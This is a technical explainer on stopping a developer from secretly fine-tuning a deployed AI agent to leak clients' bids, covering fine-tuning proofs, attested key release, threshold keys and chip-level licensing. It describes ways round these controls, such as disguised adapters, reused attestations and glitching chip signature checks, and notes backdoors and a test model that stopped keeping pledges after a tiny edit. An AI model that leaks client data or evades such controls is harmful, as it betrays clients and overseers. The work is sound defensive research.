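For longer training runs, the developer can keep a training transcript, which is a log of the examples used at each step, with copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The developer sends the holders a hash of every saved copy before learning which intervals they will check. A holder then picks intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each one, and compares the result with the next copy. Short intervals give rounding differences less time to grow.

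If the developer cheated in one interval out of 100, a holder who samples ten has only a one in ten chance of finding it. The holders should probably check every interval of a change as small as the currency repair. Storage is also a burden, because 100 copies of the full weights would take 200 terabytes. With an adapter, the developer needs to save only the adapter and the training program's working data each time.

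### Fine-Tuning Integrity

Another approach is to prove that a change stayed within limits, regardless of how the developer made it. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) presents proofs of this kind. The developer publishes a commitment to the old weights and another to the new ones. A commitment is similar to a hash but reveals nothing about the weights. The developer then proves that the difference between the two versions obeys an agreed policy, without showing the verifier any weights. The policy can limit a change in three ways.

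A limit on the norm of a weight change restricts the change's overall size. The verifier supplies a random plus or minus sign for each weight, and the developer adds up the changes to the weights using those signs. If two weights changed by 3 and 4, the possible sums are 7, 1, −1 and −7. Their root mean square is 5, which equals the norm, √(3² + 4²). The developer proves, without revealing the sums, that many such sums are below a cut-off.

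A limit on rank requires the change to have the form of a small adapter. Suppose a change has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). It equals the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 1), so its rank is 1. The developer turns the matrix into the polynomial 3 + y + 6x + 2xy and the two factors into 1 + 2x and 3 + y. The developer commits to all three polynomials, and then the verifier picks a random point, say x = 5 and y = 7. The matrix polynomial gives 110, and the factors give 11 × 10 = 110. If the last entry of the matrix were 3 instead of 2, its polynomial would give 145 and the check would fail. A false claim could match at a few points, but the real protocol chooses from so many that this almost never happens.

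Sparsity limits how many weights may change. The developer commits to a list of changes, and the verifier compares randomly weighted totals of the old and new weights. If a change were missing from the list, the difference between the totals would almost certainly not match the list.

Shang and Chen tested the proofs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory:

| Type of limit | Size of one proof | Time to check it |
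|---|---|---|
| Norm | 20–40 KB per layer | 14 milliseconds |
| Rank 8 | 4–10 KB per matrix | 5 milliseconds |
| Sparsity, up to 100 changes | 3–5 KB per block of weights | 9 milliseconds |

For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the complete proof took 8.2 minutes to create and 310 milliseconds to check, and was 3.8 megabytes in size. A general-purpose proof of the same fact would exceed a gigabyte. Creating the proof took 12 seconds for ResNet-50, an image model, and 0.8 seconds for a small six-layer network. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 hours on the same processor, which seems acceptable for a monthly update. But nobody has tried this, and Shang and Chen describe even 70 to 500 billion parameters as an unsolved engineering challenge.

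The norm test may also be looser than the paper reports. The paper states that the test rejects any change more than ten percent over the limit. But to keep honest updates from failing by chance, the paper's formula sets the cut-off for each sum at nearly eight times the limit, given the quoted error rate and a few thousand sums. A change ten percent over the limit could then pass almost every time. The holders could avoid this by having a trusted machine subtract one version of the weights from the other and measure the difference exactly. They need a cryptographic proof only if no machine they trust may see both versions.

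Rounding also complicates the rank test. If the developer adds an adapter to the original weights and rounds the result, the rounding errors destroy the low rank. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the adapter as a separate file or store the new weights more precisely.

A change can satisfy all these limits and still have serious effects. Shang and Chen acknowledge this, although they argue that backdoors usually need larger or more widespread changes than ordinary fine-tuning. The test model that stopped keeping its formal pledges after somebody edited two weights is a counterexample, since a policy that allowed 100 changed weights would have permitted the edit. If a model scores "reveal the price" at 5.00 and "refuse" at 5.01, a tiny shift can reverse its decision. Rank-8 adapters are also a standard way to teach models new behaviors, which could include leaking bids.

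The norm test would also reject some harmless changes. For example, a developer could reorder a network's internal units, together with their connections, so that most of the weights changed places but every answer stayed the same.

Numerical limits are still useful because they prevent the developer from substituting a completely different model and narrow what the holders have to test. If the currency repair is an adapter on 20 listed matrices, the auditing firm can run the agent on the same tenders with the adapter on and off. The answers should differ only where a tender involves foreign currencies. If the agent also reveals more about rivals' prices with the adapter on, the firm can refuse to sign the result.

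## Releasing the key only into protected hardware

If the auditing firm refuses to sign the result manifest, servers that check manifests will not load version 8. But the developer had to decrypt version 7 to train version 8. On an ordinary machine, the operator can copy the decrypted weights out of memory and fine-tune the copy without asking the key holders again, so approving one round of training would give the operator permanent access to the model.

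The remedy is to release the data key only to a program that runs in protected hardware, out of the operator's reach. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines with this protection. Some cloud key services can already require an attestation, the chip's signed evidence of what it is running, before they decrypt anything. For a frontier model, replacing the single key service with several key holders is still a proposal.

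### One release, step by step

Suppose that the holders have signed the recipe manifest for the currency repair, and that the laboratory and the developer's two holders will take part. The release could go like this:

1. The developer starts the training program in protected mode. The chip hashes the program as it loads, and this hash is the program's measurement.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys, the transport keys, and keeps the private one in protected memory.
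3. Each holder sends the program a challenge, a random number that the holder will accept only once.
4. The chip signs an attestation that covers the measurement, the three challenges and the public transport key.
5. Each holder checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's key, and that the challenge is the one it just sent. It also checks that debug mode, which would let the operator look inside, is off. Then it compares the measurement and the machine with the signed manifest.
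6. Each holder computes its partial decryption of the wrapped data key, encrypts the result with the transport key and sends it.
7. The program combines the partial results into the data key, decrypts version 7 in protected memory and compares its hash with the manifest.
8. The program trains version 8, encrypts it under a new data key, wraps that key with the public half of the holders' wrapping key, and erases the unencrypted weights and both data keys. Only the encrypted weights, their hash and the test results leave the machine.

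The challenges prevent the developer from reusing an attestation from an earlier honest run. If the attestation did not include the transport key, the developer could start the approved program on a protected machine, forward its genuine attestation to the holders, and have them encrypt their results to a key on an ordinary laptop.

Step 8 is also open to abuse if the developer can choose the wrapping key. The developer would choose one of its own, and version 8 would leave the machine encrypted so that only the developer could decrypt it. The manifest or the program therefore has to specify the key.

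A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. An approved program with an export function can still export the weights, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out. The holders therefore have to read the source code. They also need to know that the running program matches it, since whoever compiles the program could add code that is not in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical.

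An approved program may also turn out to have a flaw. If somebody finds one in last year's training program, the developer could run that old version, obtain the data key with a valid attestation, and use the flaw to extract the weights. The holders have to remove the old version's measurement from their lists as soon as they learn of the flaw.

### Three designs with one broker each

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain how to run a model so that the cloud company hosting it can't read the weights. Theirs is a reference design, not an account of Anthropic's own systems. The protected program sends an attestation and a temporary public key to a key service, which unwraps the data key and returns it encrypted to that program. One service has the whole wrapping key, and they consider three places to put it:

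- The service can run in the developer's cloud account. This is convenient, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can edit the release policy and then decrypt the weights. So can anyone else with permission to edit the policy, and for the tender agent those people work for the developer.
- It can run on the developer's own machine. This shuts out an intruder in the cloud account and leaves the developer in full control.
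- It can run inside the protected hardware, so that the key never leaves. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is a strong defence against thieves, but the outside holders would have no shares, and their veto would depend entirely on a program that checks their signatures.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of training. They also suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs it, which would suit a university laboratory that approves one change a month.

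*CryptoTensors*, the encrypted file format from December 2025, gives each matrix of weights its own data key and wraps those keys with one master key. The file's signed header contains the conditions for releasing the master key. The loading program checks some of them, and a remote key broker checks others, possibly including an attestation. If the conditions hold, the broker returns the master key. The design assumes a single trustworthy broker and leaves protecting it to others.

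The format needs no special hardware, so it is easy to adopt but gives only weak control over the weights. The loading program keeps the decrypted matrices in ordinary memory, where the machine's operator can copy them. A developer could also rewrite the loading program to skip the checks it is responsible for.

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in protected hardware, released its Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes an exchange much like the eight steps above, with a single-use challenge, a measurement and a transport key. The manifest is meant for AI companies whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. For the tender agent, the developer would be in the customer's position, as the party that must not get the weights.

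The company that built the model and a custodian both sign the release policy, but the custodian alone controls the key because only it operates the key broker.

OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the specification. They cover the manifest's signatures, the conditions for release, how the key is handled while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models. The reference software passes all 91. OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 processor and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

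The public demo runs the broker and the model's program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. In the run described in the Agentic AI Foundation article, the broker released the key to a program with the approved measurement and refused a program with a changed one. The 91 test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors. Passing them is good evidence that the decision logic works, but anyone who deploys the system still has to test the actual machines.

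A single broker that holds the whole key defeats a k-of-n gate, because the organisation running it can release the key without any signatures, even if the manifest requires three. To prevent this, each holder would run its own broker with one share and check the attestation itself. The brokers should preferably use software from different suppliers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that checking attestations correctly is hard, and a shared bug would make all five brokers accept a false one, much as one altered web page fooled Bybit's signers.

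### Limits of current chips

Protected hardware has to keep secrets from its owner, who in this case may be the developer. Chip makers mostly design for the easier problem of protecting a cloud customer from the cloud company's software and staff.

Thiergart and colleagues give several reasons why current AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, fall short of their Security Level 5 draft. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected mode of the central processor next to them. The draft requires the accelerator to enforce both itself. The accelerator should cut off the host computer's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and restore it only after encrypting the results.

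Current accelerators also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might write a block to the output. Each is harmless alone, but together they can export the weights piece by piece. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator checks that operations run in an approved order. Developers could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of these leaks anything. This needs no help from the chip maker but may make the software more complicated.

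A 2-terabyte model has to run on many accelerators, so its data constantly travels between chips. The draft requires encryption on those links too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links out of their design and treat the accelerator as a single device.

The manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks, which have succeeded on this kind of hardware. If an attacker extracts a key from a chip, signatures made with it look the same as legitimate ones. A bank that rents a machine in a guarded data centre can tolerate this exclusion, but it is a serious gap for the building firm, because the developer may own the machines and have months alone with them. The holders could reduce this risk by accepting only machines in a building that the developer does not control. Chips with better security features will take years to develop.

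The delay from decryption is easier to accept. The tests of *CryptoTensors* used a model with 32 billion parameters. Encryption raised the loading time from about 8 seconds to 112 in one common program for running models, and from 21 to 108 in another. After loading, the model generated text at almost exactly its normal speed. Much of the extra time went into the prototype's copying of data. For a matrix of about 300 megabytes, decryption took only 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. At that rate, one machine could decrypt 2 terabytes in about six minutes. (These tests used ordinary memory, so they leave out any slowdown from a protected mode.)

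### Copies before and after the gate

Restricting the key to protected hardware controls only the encrypted copies of the weights. If the developer trained version 7 on ordinary machines, unencrypted weights were on its disks before the key holders had anything to guard. The developer can delete those files in front of witnesses, but no calculation can prove that every copy is gone, as is also true of old key shares.

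Cryptography can prove that somebody has a piece of information, as it did when the laboratory proved that it had used its real share. It cannot prove that a developer no longer has the information, because one that secretly kept a copy can do every calculation that an honest developer can, and would pass the same tests.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic see two ways to handle this. The developer can harden its training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has encrypted them. Clients then have to take its word, or that of an auditor who was present. Alternatively, the developer can train the model inside protected hardware, so that unencrypted weights never exist anywhere else. They leave the details of that option aside, but it would require at least the following:

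- The holders generate the wrapping key before training begins.
- A protected program creates the random starting weights.
- Every accelerator in the training cluster runs in protected mode, with encrypted links to the others.
- The program encrypts each saved copy of the weights, and the training data that goes with it, before writing it to disk. After a crash, the restarted program needs the data key again, so the holders either approve each restart or authorise the program in advance to pass the key to an attested successor.
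- Researchers study the model only through programs that the holders have approved. Nobody can open the weights on a laptop to see why training went wrong.

No frontier developer has announced a training run like this. A developer that completed one would still know how it made the model and could use the same data and code to train a similar one elsewhere, for about the cost of the original training.

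Once a server has received the data key for version 7 and decrypted the weights, it can keep running them after the holders change their minds. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires the protected program to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving and wipe its key if it fails to renew. This depends on a trustworthy clock, as a manifest's expiry date does, and on the program erasing the key from memory. The demo does not show that either condition holds.

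A secret copy is less useful for an override than for theft, provided that clients check which program they are dealing with. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a user can request an attestation and encrypt the input so that only the attested program can read it. The building firm could send its bid this way to a server whose program loads only approved weights. Even if the developer had a leaky copy of the agent on another machine, that copy would never receive the bid. The firm would need software that checks attestations, and would have to avoid using the agent through an ordinary web page.

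### Computing without the whole weights

Other methods never put the whole set of weights on one machine in readable form, so there is no decrypted copy to protect. Many of them hide only the user's query, which does not stop a developer from changing its model.

One method is to calculate directly on the shares. Suppose the five holders have divided a single weight, 42, the same way they divided the key, and an input of 2 arrives. Holders 1, 3 and 5 double their shares of 64, 53 and 1, which gives 31, 9 and 2 modulo 97. Combining these with the earlier Lagrange coefficients gives 14 × 31 + 23 × 9 + 61 × 2 = 763, which is 84 modulo 97. This equals 42 × 2, calculated without anyone seeing the weight.

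Anyone who knows the input and the output can divide 84 by 2. In a real system, the intermediate results therefore stay split as well, which causes the overhead. Multiplying two split numbers turns a curve of degree 2 into one of degree 4, so all five holders have to take part and then exchange messages to bring the degree back down. Comparing two numbers takes even more rounds of messages. The university laboratory would also have to store 2 terabytes of shares and run a data centre.

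Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. ElGamal allows a little of this. Working modulo 389, doubling the second number of the stored pair (216, 252) gives (216, 115). Dividing 115 by the mask, 164, then gives 60, twice the data key of 30. Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate every calculation in a language model.

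*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the first complete encrypted processing of a prompt by Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Eight NVIDIA B200 processors took 43 seconds to produce the first token of the answer to a 128-token prompt, whereas a single B200 takes 0.02 seconds without encryption. The user's query stays encrypted throughout, but the server has the weights unencrypted, so Cerium does not protect the tender agent's clients against retraining.

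Encrypting the weights as well would take much more space. In the form the calculation requires, the weights of Llama3-8B take up 112 terabytes, which Jayashankar and colleagues compress to about 1 terabyte by exploiting regular patterns. Encrypted weights look random, so they could not be compressed this way. The answers would also be encrypted, so three holders would have to help decrypt every word. Encryption would not prevent changes, because anyone who can add encrypted numbers can add an encrypted adapter to encrypted weights. The holders would therefore still have to check which weights produced an answer before decrypting it.

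Model splitting is much simpler and gives different layers of the network to different parties. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) split Llama 3.1 8B between a client, which kept the first and last layers, and two outside servers. Three machines ran each server's part so that the client could compare their results. The speed fell from about 40 tokens per second to about 1. The method hides the weights and the query from the servers as long as at least one of them doesn't collude. It doesn't hide the weights from the model's owner, who controls the client and did the splitting.

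The table compares these systems with BOLT, which uses both calculation on shares and homomorphic encryption. BERT-Base is an older language model with about 110 million parameters.

| System | Task | Speed with protection | Normal speed | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 91 seconds on a local network | 0.005 seconds on one GPU | the query from the server, and the weights from the user |
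| Cerium | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 8.8 seconds on eight GPUs | 0.005 seconds on one GPU | only the query |
| Cerium | Llama3-8B, first token | 43 seconds on eight GPUs | 0.02 seconds on one GPU | only the query |
| Model splitting (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, generating text | about 1 token per second | about 40 tokens per second | the weights and the query from the servers |

None of these systems hides the weights from the model's owner, and all of them are far too slow for a model with a trillion parameters. Splitting has by far the lowest overhead, but it is hard to say how safe it is.

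In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike, Trask and colleagues proposed splitting a model among several parties so they could govern it together, because calculation on shares and homomorphic encryption required too much computation for training large networks. The danger is that a party with some of the layers could retrain the missing ones, a problem they called model completion. They removed parts of networks trained for image recognition and video games, then measured how much training it took to restore the original performance, given the full training data or a simulator of the task.

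The game-playing agents were harder to complete, because the attacker had no recordings of the trained agent playing. The difficulty also depended more on the type and position of the missing layers than on their number of parameters. Unlike the secrecy of Shamir's shares, the protection of a split model has to be measured for each network and each way of dividing it.

The developer would be unusually well equipped to attack. Imitating a 3-of-5 gate would require splitting the model into ten pieces and having each holder store six, as Mithril's holders do with a key. Any two holders together would then lack only one piece. If the pieces were of equal size, the developer, as holders 1 and 3, would start with nine tenths of the tender agent and would only have to retrain the missing tenth. It would also have all of the agent's training data and perhaps years of its conversations to use for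 that retraining.

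## AI chips that check approvals before they run

A developer that had secretly kept a copy of the tender agent's weights would not need to retrain the missing tenth. It could run the copy, or a version fine-tuned to leak information, on any machine with enough memory. The loader that checks manifests would not prevent this, because it is a program that the server's owner can replace.

A chip is much harder to replace than a program. If AI chips worked only with the key holders' signatures, a developer who had the weights, the software and the building still could not run a version that the holders had rejected. Such chips are still proposals, although some designs are detailed enough to give the number of transistors.

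*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an early form of the idea, in which two organisations, each worried about what the other might do with a new AI system, give each other some direct control over how they use it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) describe a version they call speculative, in which the chips themselves would start a training run only after all the required parties had signed it. If every signature were required, one party losing its key would stop all training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a k-of-n version, in which chips need signed messages from only some of several "governors", so a lost key need not stop training.

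### A second processor in a sealed box

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small separate computer, the guarantee processor. The processor checks the chip's activity against a set of rules and can stop the chip from working. They call the guarantees flexible because the rules can change after the chip has left the factory.

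They leave open what the rules should be. One for the tender agent might work like this:

1. The server sends version 8 and its result manifest towards the AI chip. The only route goes through the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor checks the signatures, the serial number, the expiry date and the hash of the weights, as the loader would.
3. If everything matches, it passes the weights on and lets the chip compute.
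4. It encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so that only approved recipients can read it.
5. If somebody cuts into the enclosure, a separate circuit destroys the secret keys and disables the AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a guarantee processor on the data path an interlock. Its advantage is that nobody has to understand or trust the inside of the AI chip. The drawback is speed, which depends on where the interlock sits. An NVIDIA H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and the chip can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting the network traffic would therefore need

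128 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%

of the chip's computing power. The links between chips would need about 3 percent, and the memory traffic 11 percent.

The network card is therefore the easiest place for an interlock, and Petrie and Aarne think an outside company could build one. This is a good choice for governing enormous training runs, which spread over many racks, but it suits the tender agent less well. A 2-terabyte model can fit inside a single rack, where the chips exchange data over faster internal links that bypass the network card. The card could also read the chips' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake those readings.

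The enclosure has to withstand tampering by an owner with plenty of time. One design has a fine conductive mesh in the walls, and sensors measure its resistance or capacitance, which changes if anyone cuts it. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, voltage spikes and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. When the sensors detect an attack, charged capacitors can burn out critical circuits. Another option is to build the chip with thousands of antifuses, which are tiny one-time switches, and respond to an attack by setting them all to the wrong position.

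A box that only shows signs of tampering would be cheaper, and would be enough to prove what a chip has done. But it couldn't guarantee a promise about the future, because a developer that had decided to override its agent might not care who found out afterwards.

Makers of cryptographic modules have built such enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the top rating under the US standard, from IBM and Private Machines. AI chips are harder to enclose because up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip has to pass through the enclosure wall. Since nobody may open the enclosure to replace a failed chip, it also needs spare chips inside, or the owner loses the whole unit when one fails. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

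### Changing the rules without the owner

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only from authorized people. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that enforces this with a multisignature, accepting an update once k different signers on a stored list have signed its hash.

An update can also change that list, or k. This makes it easy to replace a university laboratory that closes, but it could also be used to remove the approval requirement. In the 3-of-5 arrangement, the developer and one compliant outsider could sign an update that removes the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for changes to the whole system than for small adjustments, and changes to the list of signers should surely require the higher number.

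The owner can also ignore an update that tightens the rules. The remedy is a licence, a signed permission that the chip needs to keep running. Each licence has an expiry date and specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If the licence has expired or the rules are too old, the guarantee processor stops the chip. Licences can arrive by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. With three-month licences, though, the owner could keep using the old rules for up to three months.

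Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, which are closest to what the tender agent's developer wants. The owner voluntarily places its chips under certain rules for a fixed time and cannot lift them early, and the chips can prove this to outsiders. If the developer made one-year commitments and renewed each one after six months, a missed renewal would give clients six months' warning that it was preparing to stop. Petrie and Aarne point out that if a rule nobody can revoke contains a mistake, it cannot be repaired without the owner's cooperation.

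### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes a different approach to physical attack. Instead of one strong box around the chip, thousands of small circuits called security blocks sit inside it. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as a switch that sends data left or right. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the function it controls does not work.
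2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, the nonce. The chip's owner forwards it to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its function until another licence arrives.

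An old licence cannot be reused because the next nonce is different. The chip has to be off by default, since an owner who did not want to stop could block a stop signal.

Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, which allows four transistors per gate and a few thousand for the rest of the block. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

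A well-timed voltage disturbance can make one circuit skip a security check, but an attacker who wants a working chip has to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget once each block has its own protection against such disturbances and against attackers monitoring its power use. Even if the blocks were twice as large, they would take up only 1 percent of the chip, so the size constraint looks manageable.

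A more serious concern for the tender agent is that Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, while far fewer could hold a model's weights. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, 25 chips can hold 2 terabytes of weights. An attack too slow and expensive to repeat on 10,000 chips might be practical on a few dozen.

### Offline licensing

A cheaper method would use security features that AI chips already have. Ansari describes a 2024 proposal from RAND called offline licensing, in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of its processors for customers who pay.

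Offline licensing is easier to deploy than Petrie's blocks because it needs little new circuitry, but the check happens in far fewer places. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual attack, in which an attacker replaces the chip's built-in software and then disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks the signature.

Slowing a chip down is also a poor way to keep a secret. If the tender agent normally writes 40 tokens a second, slowing it to 1 percent speed would cut that to 0.4, but it could still write a ten-token message with the building firm's price in 25 seconds.

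In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated NVIDIA's A100 to study finer ways to slow a chip. Cutting the chip's shared cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of reading a prompt by 80 percent but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of the answer. The researchers want to gain time when an AI system may be misbehaving. A slowdown is sensible for that purpose, and it avoids shutting down everyone else's work on the same machine.

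### Keys in the wiring

Petrie stores the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern, so nobody can load a different key afterwards. The disadvantage is that every chip made from that pattern has the same key for life.

To check approvals from the 3-of-5 gate, a block would store either one threshold key or a list of five keys. At 256 bits per key, either is small compared with the block's 40,000 transistors. But five keys for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, come to about 104,000 bits at the highest security level. At one transistor per bit, they would take up more space than two of Petrie's blocks. The block could instead store a 256-bit hash of the list, and each licence could carry the keys. That would require a hashing circuit but hardly any memory.

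Replacing a key holder is harder. Resharing solves this for a threshold key, but with a fixed list of five keys, if one laboratory closes and its key is lost, every later approval needs three of the remaining four. If three of the five keys were lost, every chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

Key theft is worse because nobody can revoke a key that is part of a chip's wiring. A thief with three shares of the threshold key could sign licences for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie suggests having several parties sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

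Alternatively, the fixed key could sign only the current list of holders, who would sign the licences with their own keys. The fixed key's shares could then stay offline almost all the time. But the chip would need to store the current list's serial number to stop the developer from reusing an old list. A guarantee processor with secure memory could do this easily, but it would be awkward to build into thousands of tiny blocks.

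The signature method is also fixed in the circuit, so a software update can't change it as it could on a server. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, which relies on elliptic curves, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December may affect it. Petrie had already recommended putting several kinds of block in each chip, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some with no cryptography. Since the chip needs all its essential functions, an attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures would still have to get past the other blocks.

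The block without cryptography uses something like a very long password. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in it and gives the licence issuer a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of these bits. After about 100 licences over five years, the chip's owner has seen at most 5,000 bits, and so knows roughly 25 of any 50. Guessing the other 25 takes up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second. Key holders could divide each bit with Shamir's scheme and release only the shares of the bits that the nonce selects, although Petrie does not discuss this.

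Signing could become a bottleneck, because every block asks for its own licence. Ten thousand chips with 1,000 blocks each would need 10 million signatures per renewal. At 64 a second, the rate that Barbaraci and colleagues measured for FROST with seven nodes, that would take 43 hours, and one of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences per block per day. The holders could avoid this by signing one hash that covers all the nonces and sending each block a short proof that its nonce is included. (To use FROST, the blocks would have to check Schnorr signatures instead of ECDSA, which is harder to divide because its formula involves division by the secret nonce.)

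### Permission to use a chip and permission to run particular weights

A licence of this kind lets a chip run any model. The developer could get a licence for ordinary business and use the same chips to run a version of the tender agent that leaks information. If the key holders objected, they could only withhold the next licence, which would also stop everything else on those chips, and they would be very unlikely to do that over one building contract.

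Petrie leaves licences for specific weights to future work, along with licences that need several parties' approval. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes what a licence for specific weights could contain. In its theoretical model, people affected by an AI agent pledge a special currency for or against letting it continue, and the outcome is a signed licence specifying the model's identity, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. The tender agent's licence might allow version 8 to process a billion tokens before 12 March, with no fine-tuning. Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever has the signing key is the real authority, and they mention dividing the key among representatives. They assume that the chips can enforce the licence.

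Petrie and colleagues propose a simpler control, in which a guarantee processor encrypts a newly trained model so that only specific approved devices can decrypt it. The receiving chips could open only models encrypted for them, so they would not have to recognise the model themselves. This protects version 8 if it was trained on guarantee processors, but not a copy of version 7 that the developer made earlier on ordinary machines.

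### How a chip could recognise weights

To stop the old copy from running, the chip has to identify the weights it is about to use. The manifest lists a hash for each piece of the model, and each guarantee processor checks the piece for its own chip against its hash. Checking 80 gigabytes at two gigabytes a second would take 40 seconds.

A developer could bypass this check because a chip only multiplies arrays of numbers, and nothing marks an array as part of a model. The developer could load the approved version 7, pass the check, and then send in an adapter disguised as a client's documents. The agent would then compute W₀x + A(Bx) instead of W₀x, with two extra multiplications by what looked like ordinary data. A rule against multiplying data by other data would not work, because language models do this whenever they compare the words of a prompt with one another.

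So the chip has to check the program too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare every operation, either in advance or as it happens, and that the guarantee processor recompute a random sample. They would like it to be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Suppose that it can recheck one operation in 192. It would catch a single false declaration only 0.5 percent of the time, but the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 is

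1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

An adapter on 20 matrices adds 40 matrix multiplications per token, so a developer that hid them would make 1,000 false declarations in 25 tokens.

Declarations can't be made in advance for models that send each token to different parts of the network depending on what the token is. The guarantee processor has to keep a running log instead. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add 10 kilobytes a second to the log, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. The tender agent's 25 chips would add only 250 kilobytes a second.

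The chip must also distinguish fine-tuning from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Inference leaves the weights alone. Each step of fine-tuning replaces them:

W ← W − η·G

Here G is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Limits on computing power don't help, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training, according to Ansari. Ansari also cites programs that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested these programs against developers who disguise their work. Training methods that try small random changes to the weights and keep the ones that score better would be especially hard to detect, because every trial looks like inference.

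A list of permitted weights and programs avoids most of this guesswork. Fine-tuning the agent by any method produces weights with a different hash, so the chip rejects them. To allow an approved repair, the list can specify the training program and the starting weights, as the recipe manifest does.

A strict list would make research impossible, though, because researchers change weights constantly. The developer would presumably keep strict chips for serving clients and looser ones for experiments, and it could run a leaky agent on the looser ones. The building firm would then have to check that its bid was going to a strict chip, which again requires attestation. The new hardware would mainly make that attestation much harder for the chip's owner to fake.

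### How far along the designs are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware in April 2026. The ratings for the relevant ones, with the most concrete work so far, are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Most concrete work |
|---|---|---|
| Licences based on existing chip security | near-term; requires R&D to resist a state with physical access | Intel On Demand, a commercial relative |
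| Embedded off-switches | requires R&D | Petrie's circuit-level design |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | requires R&D | a prototype that measures a chip's power use |
| Several parties must sign before a training run | speculative | no prototype |

Ansari's open questions about the table's last row include how to manage the keys, who should sign, and how much delay the signatures would add. Weight-specific licences would need most of what the table lists, plus a reliable way to recognise weights.

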